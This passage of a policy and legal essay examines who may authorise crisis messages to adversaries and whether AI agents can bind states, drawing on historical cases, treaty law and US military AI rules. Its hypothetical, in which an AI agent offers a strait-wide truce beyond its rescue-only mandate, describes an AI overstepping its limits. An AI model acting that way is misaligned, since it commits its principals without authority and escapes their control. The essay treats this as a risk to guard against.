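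The instruction gives more helpful guidance for cases where the other side makes the offer. American personnel may receive a proposed text, but must explain that they need approval before any negotiation and must report the proposal promptly. An uncrewed vessel could do this with a fixed reply. If the two sides later sign an agreement with equally authentic versions in two languages, a qualified translator must certify that the versions have the same meaning, so a person would have to certify an AI translation.

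Congress mostly learns about agreements afterwards. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the text of international agreements other than treaties. Agencies must also consult the secretary of state before concluding one, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), an amendment extended the act to some non-binding documents. But the amendment exempts documents made under the Pentagon's own authorities, which probably excludes many informal understandings between armed forces.

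This paperwork suits talks that last months. In an acute crisis, the president can skip most of it by instructing an envoy directly.

### Influence messages to foreign audiences

Leaflets, broadcasts and social media posts meant to influence foreigners have a separate approval process. The US military calls this work military information support operations, formerly psychological operations. In outline, the secretary of defense approves a programme with its audiences, objectives and themes. The combatant commander then approves individual products within those themes, and can usually delegate this to the commander of a joint task force.

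Diplomats normally have a say as well, at least outside war zones, but the Pentagon has sometimes limited their role. In 2024 Reuters reported that the military had run a covert social media campaign in the Philippines to discredit Chinese Covid-19 vaccines, despite objections from American diplomats. According to Reuters, a 2019 order signed by Mark Esper, then defense secretary, had let commanders bypass the State Department in campaigns against China and Russia.

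The two routes can overlap. A leaflet that tells enemy soldiers how to surrender safely is an influence product, but it also contains a promise about how American troops will treat them. If a commander let an AI system write such leaflets within approved themes, the system could make a promise that nobody in the influence chain had authority to make.

### China and Britain

Below China's Central Military Commission, a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a party committee makes the important decisions collectively. PLA rules let commanders act alone in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards, but few officers would probably rely on that exception to bargain with a foreigner. Shared authority would also complicate the use of an AI agent, because it might be hard to name one officer the agent was speaking for.

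British ministers exercise the Crown's powers over foreign policy and the armed forces, and answer to Parliament for how they do it. No minister can take every decision personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that when a civil servant decides on a minister's behalf, the law treats the decision as the minister's own, so strictly speaking the minister has not delegated anything.

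### Rules of engagement and nuclear predelegation

Governments have long set limits in advance on acts much more dangerous than sending a message, through rules of engagement that define when military units may use force. The American standing rules let a unit commander respond to a hostile act, or to a clear sign of hostile intent, without asking anyone. They also call for a warning first when time and circumstances permit, so the commander already has standing authorisation to send one kind of crisis message. For most purposes other than self-defence, commanders may use any lawful force the mission requires unless a superior has reserved the decision. In negotiation, by contrast, everything is forbidden until someone authorises it.

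Phrases like "hostile intent" are the weak point because no drafter can define them completely. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, after the crew had not treated the aircraft as a threat. The Navy then put more stress on a captain's duty to act early. The following year the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Several other errors contributed to that disaster, but the lesson of the *Stark* probably made the crew readier to fire.

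In 1957, President Eisenhower approved the principle that certain senior commanders could use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president, and they received detailed instructions in 1959. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president in January 1961 that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Part of the problem was that the same loss of communication that gave a commander this power also prevented anyone from revoking it. A navy would create a similar problem if it let an AI agent say more to an adversary whenever jamming cut the agent's link to shore.

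Moscow was more cautious in Cuba. General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet forces there, never had authority during the crisis to order the use of nuclear missiles, according to Kramer's *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (1995).

Rules of engagement and Eisenhower's instructions both authorise an act under stated conditions. A conversation is harder to authorise in advance because the adversary can raise a subject that whoever drafted the authorisation never considered.

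### The Scali–Feklisov talks

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government treated a lunch conversation as a Soviet offer. On 26 October 1962, John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, met Aleksandr Feklisov at the Occidental Restaurant in Washington. Feklisov, who used the name Fomin, worked at the Soviet embassy and headed the KGB's station there. By Scali's account, Feklisov was afraid of war and asked what Scali thought of a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba.

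Scali took this straight to the State Department. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, considered it the first concrete offer from the Soviet leadership. A private letter from Khrushchev arrived late that afternoon, but on its own it promised little beyond keeping weapons off future Soviet shipments. Kennedy's advisers read it together with Scali's report and concluded that they had an acceptable proposal. Rusk sent Scali back that evening to tell Feklisov, on the highest authority, that the proposal had real possibilities. Feklisov asked several times whether Scali spoke for the White House. He then suggested that UN observers also watch American forces withdraw from the southern United States. Scali had no instructions on that and did not take it up.

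Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, found a Soviet cable in which Feklisov gave the opposite account of the lunch. In his version, Scali was the frightened one and proposed a settlement, which Feklisov did not take for a formal American offer. Feklisov also had to explain to his superiors who Scali was, which would have been odd if Moscow had already been using Scali as a channel. The cable reached KGB headquarters at 2:20 pm Moscow time on 27 October, nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent his letter, and then stayed in the KGB chairman's office for four hours. By the time the foreign ministry received it, Khrushchev had sent a second letter demanding the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

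This is strong evidence that Moscow did not authorise the terms, though the files came from the KGB's successor agency as part of a publishing project and may be incomplete. It is also unclear from the files which man proposed the terms. In an account published by the Russian International Affairs Council, Feklisov's family maintains that Scali brought them. Fursenko and Naftali think that the two men, under strain, may have settled on a formula that the UN secretary-general had already been suggesting. Feklisov also seems not to have had clearance from his own embassy. Russian Life (2012) claims that no Soviet official in Washington, spies included, could act without the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. But Feklisov left for the second meeting before he had finished telling Dobrynin about the first, and in 1994 the two were still arguing about whether Dobrynin should have signed the cable.

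Kennedy was wrongly convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. This did little harm, because Kennedy made the deal by sending his brother Robert to Dobrynin on 27 October. US officials had judged Feklisov's authority by his job, and a KGB station chief looked like someone who would carry an official message. Scali held no office, but at the second meeting he had instructions and followed them, while Feklisov had none.

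### General Milley's calls to Beijing

The dispute over General Mark Milley's calls shows that officials in one government can disagree about whether it authorised a contact. Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. In September 2021 a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described the calls as secret.

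Milley responded in testimony at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). He said that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an American attack, that President Trump did not intend one, and that the secretary of defense had directed him to tell the Chinese so. By his account, he made the October call at Esper's direction with eight people sitting in, and reported on it within half an hour. On 31 December, the Chinese asked for the second call. A Pentagon official responsible for Asia policy helped arrange it and made a preliminary call on 6 January. Eleven people attended the second call. Afterwards Milley told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it, and then briefed Christopher Miller, the acting secretary of defense. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline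 of Communications* (2021) reports that memos he gave the committee list earlier calls to Li in December 2019 and April 2020.

Miller had already told Fox News that he "did not and would not ever authorize" such secret calls, and he called on Milley to resign. Mediaite's *Former Defense Secretary Denies Authorizing Mark Milley Conversations* reports that he also said the chain of command does not run through the chairman. The Washington Times (2021) reported that two senior officials who worked on China, Matt Pottinger at the White House and David Stilwell at the State Department, had not known about the calls either.

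These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Miller took over on 9 November 2020, so approving the October call fell to Esper. Milley testified that he coordinated the January call with Miller's staff beforehand and briefed Miller afterwards, but he did not say that Miller personally approved it. Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021) describes the testimony accurately, but officials can know about a call without authorising it. Miller's point about the chain of command is weaker, because Milley was passing on a message, not ordering forces to move.

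It is less clear what Milley was allowed to say. Woodward and Costa wrote that he had promised to call Li ahead of any attack. Milley later told a House committee that he had said he would probably call, while insisting that no attack was coming. An instruction to calm the Chinese covers the reassurance, but it is much harder to read as permission to promise a warning of a military operation, even one that nobody was planning. If a general with eight or eleven people listening can stray that far while trying to reassure, an AI agent with permission to reassure could do it too.

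### Whether an AI system can hold delegated authority

An AI agent that sends messages might hold authority itself, as a lieutenant does, or it might only be a tool through which a named person exercises theirs, as a signal lamp is.

Existing law favours treating an AI system as a tool rather than a delegate. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in an unforeseen way. The Pentagon's instruction gives negotiating duties to "personnel", which an AI agent is not. Australia's Migration Act allows the immigration minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, but the law counts those decisions as the minister's, much as *Carltona* does with those of civil servants.

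A lieutenant can face a court martial for exceeding her authority, and knowing this makes her more careful. A language model can ask what an ambiguous limit means and can decline a request, but nobody can court-martial it. If a commander delegated authority to an AI agent as if to a lieutenant, no one at that step in the chain would be accountable for the choice of words.

The opposing argument is that an officer who gives standing authorisation does not choose the agent's words or when it sends them, and the agent may have to judge whether an unexpected reply still falls within its limits. When a person does this we call it discretion, so it seems artificial to describe the result as the officer's own decision. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the National Defense University, that as AI systems gain autonomy, human authority shifts to design and advance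 authorisation, and that it then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, making it harder to say who was responsible. They are writing about military operations in general and offer no cases. But if they are right, there is some reason to treat the agent openly as a delegate, with a written grant and an expiry date, so that everyone can see who gave it which powers.

An Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), shows how the instrument view can go wrong. A tax officer entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum, which he paid. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest, and two of the three appeal judges agreed because the officer had never decided to waive it. The third judge objected that this would let agencies disown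 what their computers had sent. If a foreign navy moved its ships in response to an AI agent's offer, the government using the agent could disown the offer in the same way.

The instrument view still seems better for crisis messages, because it fits the present rules and keeps a person answerable. But that person must accept the agent's messages as their own, including ones they would not have written, and must already have had the authority to send them. A duty officer who may approve only safety calls cannot authorise an agent to offer a withdrawal, however carefully the officer words its instructions.

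## Whose word binds a state

In *Pintarich*, Australian judges allowed the tax office to disown its computer's letter under Australian law. Whether a government can disown a message to another government depends on international law. The relevant rules predate AI agents and do not mention them. Under these rules, whether the state has made a binding commitment is a separate question from whether sending the message was the state's own act. The two are easy to confuse after a mistaken message.

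### Who can make a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on who can agree to a treaty. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the parties call it, so an exchange of text messages between two naval headquarters could in principle be one. Spoken agreements fall outside the convention but can still be legally binding. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Its lawyers still accept much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

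Under Article 7, a person represents a state if he or she produces full powers, or if the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that those states meant to do without the document. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need full powers. An ambassador does not need them to settle the text of a treaty with the host country, but this exemption does not extend to agreeing to be bound by it. The article does not list generals or admirals among the exempt officials.

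Full powers designate "a person or persons", so on the ordinary meaning of that phrase a government could not issue them to an AI agent. It would seldom need to, because a foreign minister who approves a text and has an AI system send it has given her own consent, just as if a clerk had sent it. The difficult case is when an AI system sends a text that nobody with treaty-making authority approved.

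Under Article 8, an act by a person without that authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The UN drafters' 1966 commentary gives two examples. In 1908 the American minister to Romania signed two conventions without any authority. At Stresa in 1951, one delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorised him. In both cases the governments later ratified, which gave the signatures legal effect. Article 8 also refers to "a person", so read literally it does not cover an AI agent. But the same rule presumably applies, since it would be strange for a machine's unauthorised signature to have more legal effect than a diplomat's.

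Articles 46 and 47 make it harder for a state to escape a commitment. They apply when its representative had the power to bind it but should not have used that power in that way. Under Article 46, a state cannot escape a treaty by showing that its consent broke its own law on treaty-making, unless the breach was obvious to any state acting in good faith and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Nigeria used this argument against Cameroon to contest a maritime boundary that Nigeria's head of state had accepted in 1975. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, rejected it in 2002 and held that states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutions. An American official's failure to follow the Circular 175 procedure would therefore rarely release the United States from an agreement.

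Article 47 deals with a state's instructions to a particular representative, such as a limit on the concessions she may make. If she ignores the limit, her state may dismiss her, but it is still bound unless it told the other negotiating states about the limit before she gave its consent.

A state cannot rely on what its representative privately meant. Bahrain's foreign minister signed the minutes of a meeting with Qatar in 1990 and later said that he had never intended to make a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were a binding agreement because of what they contained and the circumstances in which he signed them. If a minister signs AI-written minutes without noticing a commitment in them, arguing that the model had no intentions will not help the state.

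### Promises by one state alone

A state can also bind itself by a promise that the other side never formally accepts. In July 1919 a Danish diplomat told Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not object to Norway's claim to Spitsbergen, and asked Norway not to object to Denmark's claim to the whole of Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen told him in conversation that Norway would make no difficulties. After Norway claimed part of eastern Greenland in 1931, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Ihlen's answer obliged Norway not to contest Danish sovereignty there. Lawyers still argue about whether his answer was a unilateral promise or part of an agreement between the two states.

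In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers said several times that France would stop such tests after that year's series. The ICJ held that these statements bound France, and so did not rule on whether the tests were lawful. It considered the statements as a whole, including a press conference, a letter from the president and remarks by the defence minister. An AI agent that repeated the same reassurance dozens of times a day could create a similar record, if someone with authority backed the statements.

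The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Vienna Convention, drew on such cases for ten guiding principles on declarations by one state. A declaration binds the state only if the person making it has the power to do so. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their office, and a state may authorise others to bind it within their own fields. The declaration may be spoken or written, but its terms must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt it is read narrowly. A state may not withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, and whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration.

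The Commission based its point about other officials on a 2006 judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. The ICJ accepted that ministers with technical portfolios, and even certain officials, might bind a state on matters within their field. But it found that a promise by Rwanda's justice minister to withdraw reservations to human rights treaties was too vague to bind the state. An admiral's assurance that his ships will hold their fire for the next hour is specific and arguably within his field. An AI agent holds no office, so if it gave the same assurance on its own, a court would have to ask whether the admiral had adopted the statement.

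General Milley's reported promise to call General Li before an attack would probably fail these tests, because he hedged it, by his own account, and had no evident authority to make it.

An offer made in bargaining is also unlikely to count as a binding declaration. In 1986, judges of the ICJ declined to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to a news agency about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could have signed an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. An offer such as "We will withdraw if you withdraw" likewise creates no obligation until the other side accepts it, and then only if someone with authority made the offer.

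Governments sometimes choose not to put a commitment in legal form. Robert Kennedy assured Dobrynin orally that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and he handed back a letter in which Khrushchev had put the assurance in writing. The United States still removed the missiles in 1963. An adversary deciding whether to trust a message in a crisis may care less about the law than about whether the person who sent it can deliver.

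### When a message counts as the state's act

The rules of attribution determine when conduct counts as the act of a state. The International Law Commission set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law.

Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, from ministers to junior officials and soldiers. Under Article 7 this holds even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. The leading case involves two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to a barracks when he did not pay, and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their status and the means it gave them. Spain had argued in 1898 that without such a rule, foreigners would usually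 have no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. The argument applies at least as strongly to an AI agent, since the adversary can see neither its instructions nor how it works.

An AI agent is probably not an organ of the state, because the International Law Commission uses "person or entity" to mean natural and legal persons, and an AI system is neither. But the officers who connected the agent to the radio and left it running are organs of the state. It seems natural to treat the agent's message as an act of the navy, like a shot from one of the navy's guns, though no international court appears to have ruled on such a case.

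Attribution is more complicated when a company's employees run the agent for the navy. Article 5 attributes their conduct to the state only when national law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority. Otherwise, attribution depends on Article 8, which covers people who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. When such people go beyond their instructions, the test is whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. An unrequested truce offer during a rescue operation could be judged either way. A navy could avoid this dispute by keeping its own officers in charge of the agent.

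If a hacker takes over the agent's link and sends a threat, the threat is not the state's act. The state might still be responsible for failing to prevent the intrusion, if it owed the other state a duty to do so. The Commission gives the example of a mob that seizes an embassy. The host government is not responsible for what the mob does, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building.

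An unauthorised message can therefore be the state's act without creating a valid agreement. This is because the rules on treaties protect a state from commitments made by people it never chose to represent it, while attribution protects other states from the harm that its officials do, whatever their secret orders were. A lieutenant who signs away a province does not bind his state, but the state is responsible if he shells a village. The Commission's commentary states expressly that the rules on who may enter into commitments have nothing to do with attribution for the purposes of responsibility.

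A state is liable for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation. An unauthorised offer to withdraw ships normally breaches no obligation. A threat to fire on a foreign ship that is doing nothing wrong might breach the UN Charter's ban on threats of force, and the government could not defend itself by showing that the AI agent had exceeded its instructions. The threat is therefore the larger legal risk, although the offer may cause more political trouble.

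### Terms made in the field

Commanders have long negotiated with the enemy, usually without full powers. The Hague Regulations of 1907, the main treaty rules on the subject, cover envoys, surrenders and armistices in land war.

An envoy, or *parlementaire*, is a person whom one side has authorised to communicate with the other and who comes forward with a white flag. The enemy may not attack him or the bugler, flag-bearer and interpreter who accompany him. The enemy commander may refuse to receive him, and may detain him temporarily if he abuses his mission, for example by spying. A drone with a white flag does not fit this definition, so an army that shot one down would probably not violate the rule on envoys. A human envoy who carried an AI translator would keep his protection, though the enemy could reasonably object to its microphone.

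A capitulation is an agreement to surrender a force or a place, which both sides must observe scrupulously once it is settled. An armistice suspends military operations, either everywhere or in one area. If it has no fixed length, either side may resume fighting after giving the agreed warning. A serious violation by one side lets the other denounce the armistice and, if the matter is urgent, resume fighting at once. Each side must also notify its authorities and troops of the armistice officially and in good time. If an AI agent agreed a truce with the enemy before its own side's gunners had heard of it, they could keep firing after it began, which is the danger the notification rule is meant to prevent.

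By custom, a commander may make terms about the troops under his command and the fighting in his area, but he may not settle political questions without special authority. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, allowed commanding officers to conclude an armistice for their own district. The armistice needed ratification by their superiors, and if they refused, it ended as soon as the enemy learned of the refusal.

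### Sherman's terms to Johnston

General William T. Sherman tested these limits two years later, in mid-April 1865, as the Confederacy was collapsing. Robert E. Lee had surrendered his army to Ulysses S. Grant in Virginia, and Sherman was facing the other main Confederate army, under Joseph E. Johnston, in North Carolina. Sherman and Johnston met at a farmhouse near Durham on 17 April, just after Sherman had learned that President Lincoln was dead.

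Johnston proposed that they negotiate an end to the whole war, not just one army's surrender, and on 18 April they signed a "basis of agreement" for all the remaining Confederate forces. The soldiers would take their weapons home and deposit them in state arsenals. The president would recognise the existing Southern state governments once their officials had sworn loyalty to the Constitution. Southerners would receive a general amnesty and keep their political rights and property. The agreement did not define "property", and slavery was still legal in parts of the country. Meanwhile the armies would stay where they were, and either side could end the truce with 48 hours' notice.

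The cabinet rejected the agreement on 21 April. Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, published his objections in the newspapers, beginning with Sherman's lack of authority. He also published an order sent to Grant on 3 March, after Lee had suggested talks: "you are not to decide, discuss, or confer upon any political question". Sherman protested that nobody had sent him a copy. He also believed he was carrying out the wishes of Lincoln, with whom he had discussed a generous peace three weeks earlier.

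Neither side could claim that the other had deceived it, because in the agreement's last sentence both generals admitted that they lacked full power to carry out the terms and promised to seek it. When Washington refused, Sherman gave notice that the truce would end, and on 26 April Johnston surrendered on roughly the terms that Lee had received. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, had wanted Johnston to disband his infantry and escape with the cavalry, but the surrender was still effective because it covered only the troops under Johnston's own command.

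The Union did not regard the Confederacy as a state, so treaty law did not apply, but the episode is still a useful model for an AI agent's mistakes. Sherman was able, well informed and loyal, yet he wrongly inferred what his superior wanted from an old conversation after the situation had changed. An agent with a broad goal and a long record of past instructions could easily do the same. The sentence about missing authority, together with the notice period, limited the damage.

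The Convention of El Arish shows what can happen without those precautions. In January 1800 a British naval officer, Sidney Smith, helped arrange terms under which a French army could leave Egypt for home with its weapons. The British government had already ordered its admiral in the Mediterranean to accept nothing less than the army's surrender as prisoners of war. By the time the government decided to honour the terms, fighting had resumed and the French had beaten an Ottoman army near Cairo.

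### Surrendering to drones and robots

Soldiers have already surrendered to uncrewed machines. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka island waved white cloths at a small American reconnaissance drone because they had learned that naval gunfire followed its flights. In September 2022, Ukraine opened a surrender hotline for Russian soldiers, and later that year its armed forces published instructions for surrendering to a drone. Soldiers were to arrange a place and time, raise their hands when the drone appeared, and follow it to Ukrainian lines.

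Most cases are less orderly. In May 2023 a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, was alone in a trench near Bakhmut with Ukrainian drones above him, and gestured to them to spare him. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians watching the video feed sent a drone carrying a note instead of an explosive. Anitin obeyed the note's instructions to surrender and follow the drone. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said that its drones and explosive-laden ground robots had taken a fortified position in the Kharkiv region without infantry. One robot blew up at the entrance to a bunker, and as another approached, the soldiers inside held up a piece of cardboard to signal their surrender. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines.

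In these cases, the machines conveyed only a note, a threat by their presence, and a direction to walk in. In Anitin's case, people watching through a camera recognised his gesture and decided not to kill him. The brigade's robots in 2025 were also remotely operated. Ukrainian units publish their successes, so these accounts can't be used to estimate how often a drone crew misses or ignores an attempt to surrender.

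The surrender of an individual soldier differs legally from a capitulation because it requires no agreement. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a soldier who clearly shows that he intends to surrender is protected from attack as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. An AI system on a drone would therefore have no terms to negotiate, and a fixed message such as "Put down your weapon and follow me" would suit a standing authorisation. The system should not be able to add promises, such as that the prisoner will be home in a month. The more serious risk is that it fails to recognise an improvised white flag, such as a piece of cardboard.

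### False offers of truce or surrender

Armies may deceive each other with decoys, ambushes and false radio traffic, but Additional Protocol I forbids them to kill, injure or capture an enemy by perfidy. It defines perfidy as leading an enemy to trust that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. Its examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce. The Hague Regulations separately prohibit the improper use of a flag of truce.

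The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a similar rule. The US Army's 1956 field manual called it treacherous to broadcast to the enemy that the two sides had agreed an armistice when they had not. If a commander had an AI agent send such a message to lure enemy troops out of cover so he could fire on them, he would be responsible for it, even if he had not chosen the words.

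If an agent offers a false truce by mistake, the offer is not perfidy, because perfidy requires intent and no person intended to deceive. But a commander can form that intent later. Suppose he discovers that the enemy has accepted his agent's unauthorised truce and is moving wounded men across open ground. If he then attacks without first telling the enemy that there is no truce, he is knowingly exploiting its trust. A court might well call that perfidy, even though he had no part in the original message.

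### When an AI agent offers a truce outside its mandate

Suppose the collision in the invented case has led to fighting. An admiral authorises an AI agent to contact the foreign navy only to arrange the rescue of survivors. The agent proposes a 48-hour truce throughout the strait in exchange for help with the search. The foreign navy accepts and recalls its submarines.

Nobody with full powers approved the truce, so as a treaty it has no legal effect unless the government confirms it. The foreign navy's best argument is that commanders customarily agree local ceasefires, and that a message from the admiral's headquarters looked like one. This would be fairly convincing for the water around the wreck, but less so for the whole strait, where other commanders' forces and perhaps another country's ships are operating. Sending the message is probably the state's act in either case, but this has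 little legal consequence because offering a truce breaches no obligation.

The government can therefore probably repudiate the truce, but it should do so openly and give the foreign navy time to react. Under the Vienna Convention, if a treaty turns out to be invalid, acts that a party performed in good faith before the other side raised the problem do not become unlawful for that reason alone, and each party may ask the other to restore the earlier position as far as possible. By analogy, the admiral should let the submarines return to their earlier positions before he attacks. He may prefer to have his superiors approve the truce instead.

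The result is clearer if the foreign navy knew of the limit. The agent might have opened with a notice that it was an automated system, that it could discuss only the rescue, and that no other proposal was valid without the admiral's written confirmation. Like the last sentence of Sherman and Johnston's agreement, such a notice would leave the other side no good ground to rely on the truce. Article 47 requires a state to notify the other side of the limit before its representative consents, so the notice has to come at the start, and the state would be unwise to rely on a policy document on its own navy's website. If the foreign navy learned of the limit only by spying, Article 47 does not strictly help, though a judge would have little sympathy for a party that accepted an offer it knew to be unauthorised.

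But such a notice does not prevent attribution. If the same agent threatened to sink the rescue boats, the threat would probably still be the state's act, because Article 7 of the 2001 articles covers officials even when they have plainly exceeded their powers. The state can use the foreign navy's knowledge of the limit to contest an agreement much more easily than to contest a claim for harm.

Finally, suppose that the admiral discovers the truce after an hour, says nothing and uses the quiet to tow his damaged ships to port. The drafters of the Vienna Convention thought that a state could implicitly confirm an unauthorised act by invoking the agreement or otherwise behaving as though it were in effect. The International Law Commission noted in its 2006 principles that silence can bind a state in situations where others may reasonably rely on it. In the 1962 *Temple of Preah Vihear* case,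 the ICJ held Thailand to a border map that it had received in 1908 and had not challenged for decades, while enjoying the benefits of a stable frontier.

No text sets how long a state may stay silent before its silence confirms what its agent said. An hour in a confused battle is hardly comparable to fifty years, and silence while the state checks the agent's statement should not count as confirmation. Towing the ships through water that the truce had made safe is much stronger evidence of confirmation, especially if the admiral's superiors knew. The safest course is to send a short holding message at once, saying that the offer is under review and that nobody has yet confirmed it.

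If the agent's message was not already the state's act, for example because a contractor's employees had gone far beyond their task, it could still become so under Article 11, which attributes conduct to a state that "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The International Law Commission requires adoption to be clear and unequivocal, and general approval is not enough. Iran met this standard in 1979, when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed the militants' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran and decided to continue it. Adoption can also be inferred from a state's conduct, but a government that merely kept quiet about a contractor's message would probably not have adopted it.

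### How far commercial law helps

In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may copy into their own legislation. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it without human review. The Model Law attributes the system's actions to the person who uses it to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed another method of attribution, and an unexpected result does not by itself change this. Under an optional provision, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

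A Singapore case shows the problem this provision addresses. In April 2017 a fault on the trading platform Quoine made its software buy the cryptocurrency ether for other traders' accounts from a firm called B2C2, whose program was selling it at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he had not been planning to exploit a mistake. If a foreign navy's AI system received the notice that an agent could discuss only the rescue, and accepted the truce anyway, the two governments might similarly argue over whose knowledge counted.

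Some of this transfers well to crisis messages. Making the user responsible for the system fits the view of AI agents as instruments, and the provision on surprises resembles the protection Article 47 gives a state that has told its counterpart of a limit on its representative's authority. Two navies could also borrow the model law's idea of an agreed method of attribution and settle in peacetime that an offer counts only if a named officer confirms it.

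The analogy with commercial law fails because an admiral who uses an automated system to offer a truce may have no power to commit his country, whereas a company that uses one to buy steel already has the power to buy it. Making the admiral answerable for the system's messages does not give him that power. Commercial law also assumes that a court can decide who was right and order payment, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgment would come years after the crisis.

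## What national rules on military AI cover

International law mostly deals with an AI agent's unauthorised offer after the adversary has received it. A rule requiring a person to approve the offer before the agent sends it would have to come from the government that runs the agent. Several governments have published rules on military AI, but nearly all the detailed ones concern the use of force, so most of them do not cover a system that only communicates with an adversary.

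### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2012 version, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", and the 2023 definition is almost identical. An AI agent that bargains over a radio does not select or engage targets, so it falls outside this definition.

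The directive also exempts cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. If the patrol vessel in the invented case has no weapons, the directive does not apply to it. If it has a gun, the directive covers how the gun fires. The directive comes closest to regulating messages by requiring people who authorise or operate such a weapon to follow the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). American rules of engagement call for a warning when time permits, so an officer who sets an autonomous gun to guard a ship should know how an approaching crew will be warned.

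Some procedures in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, would also suit messages to adversaries well. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not attack targets the operator had not already selected. An equivalent rule for an AI agent would let it repeat an approved position while the enemy jams its link to its operator, but not raise a new subject.

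An update to the directive is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right. Even that wider definition would extend no further than software that helps to decide what to strike.

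### The 2024 framework and human control of nuclear weapons

The Biden administration had written broader rules. In October 2024 it published a framework for AI in national security alongside a presidential directive, National Security Memorandum 25. The framework banned some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others. One ban required agencies to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Ending a nuclear war would require messages to the enemy, and the president would decide partly on the enemy's replies, so the ban could arguably have prevented an AI agent from handling that exchange alone. No other part of the framework came close to covering crisis messages.

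NSPM-11 rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". This almost certainly includes the framework, which the Biden administration wrote to carry out Memorandum 25, although NSPM-11 does not name it.

The new memorandum has no clause on messages to an adversary either. It defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which leaves no place in the chain for an AI agent and supports treating the agent as a tool. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning someone can monitor them and take corrective action. This is a weak safeguard for messages, because an officer can switch off an agent a second after it proposes a truce, but the enemy will already have the proposal. Another clause makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but only for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The memorandum also calls for a classified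 annex, so there may be rules on crisis messages that outsiders cannot see.

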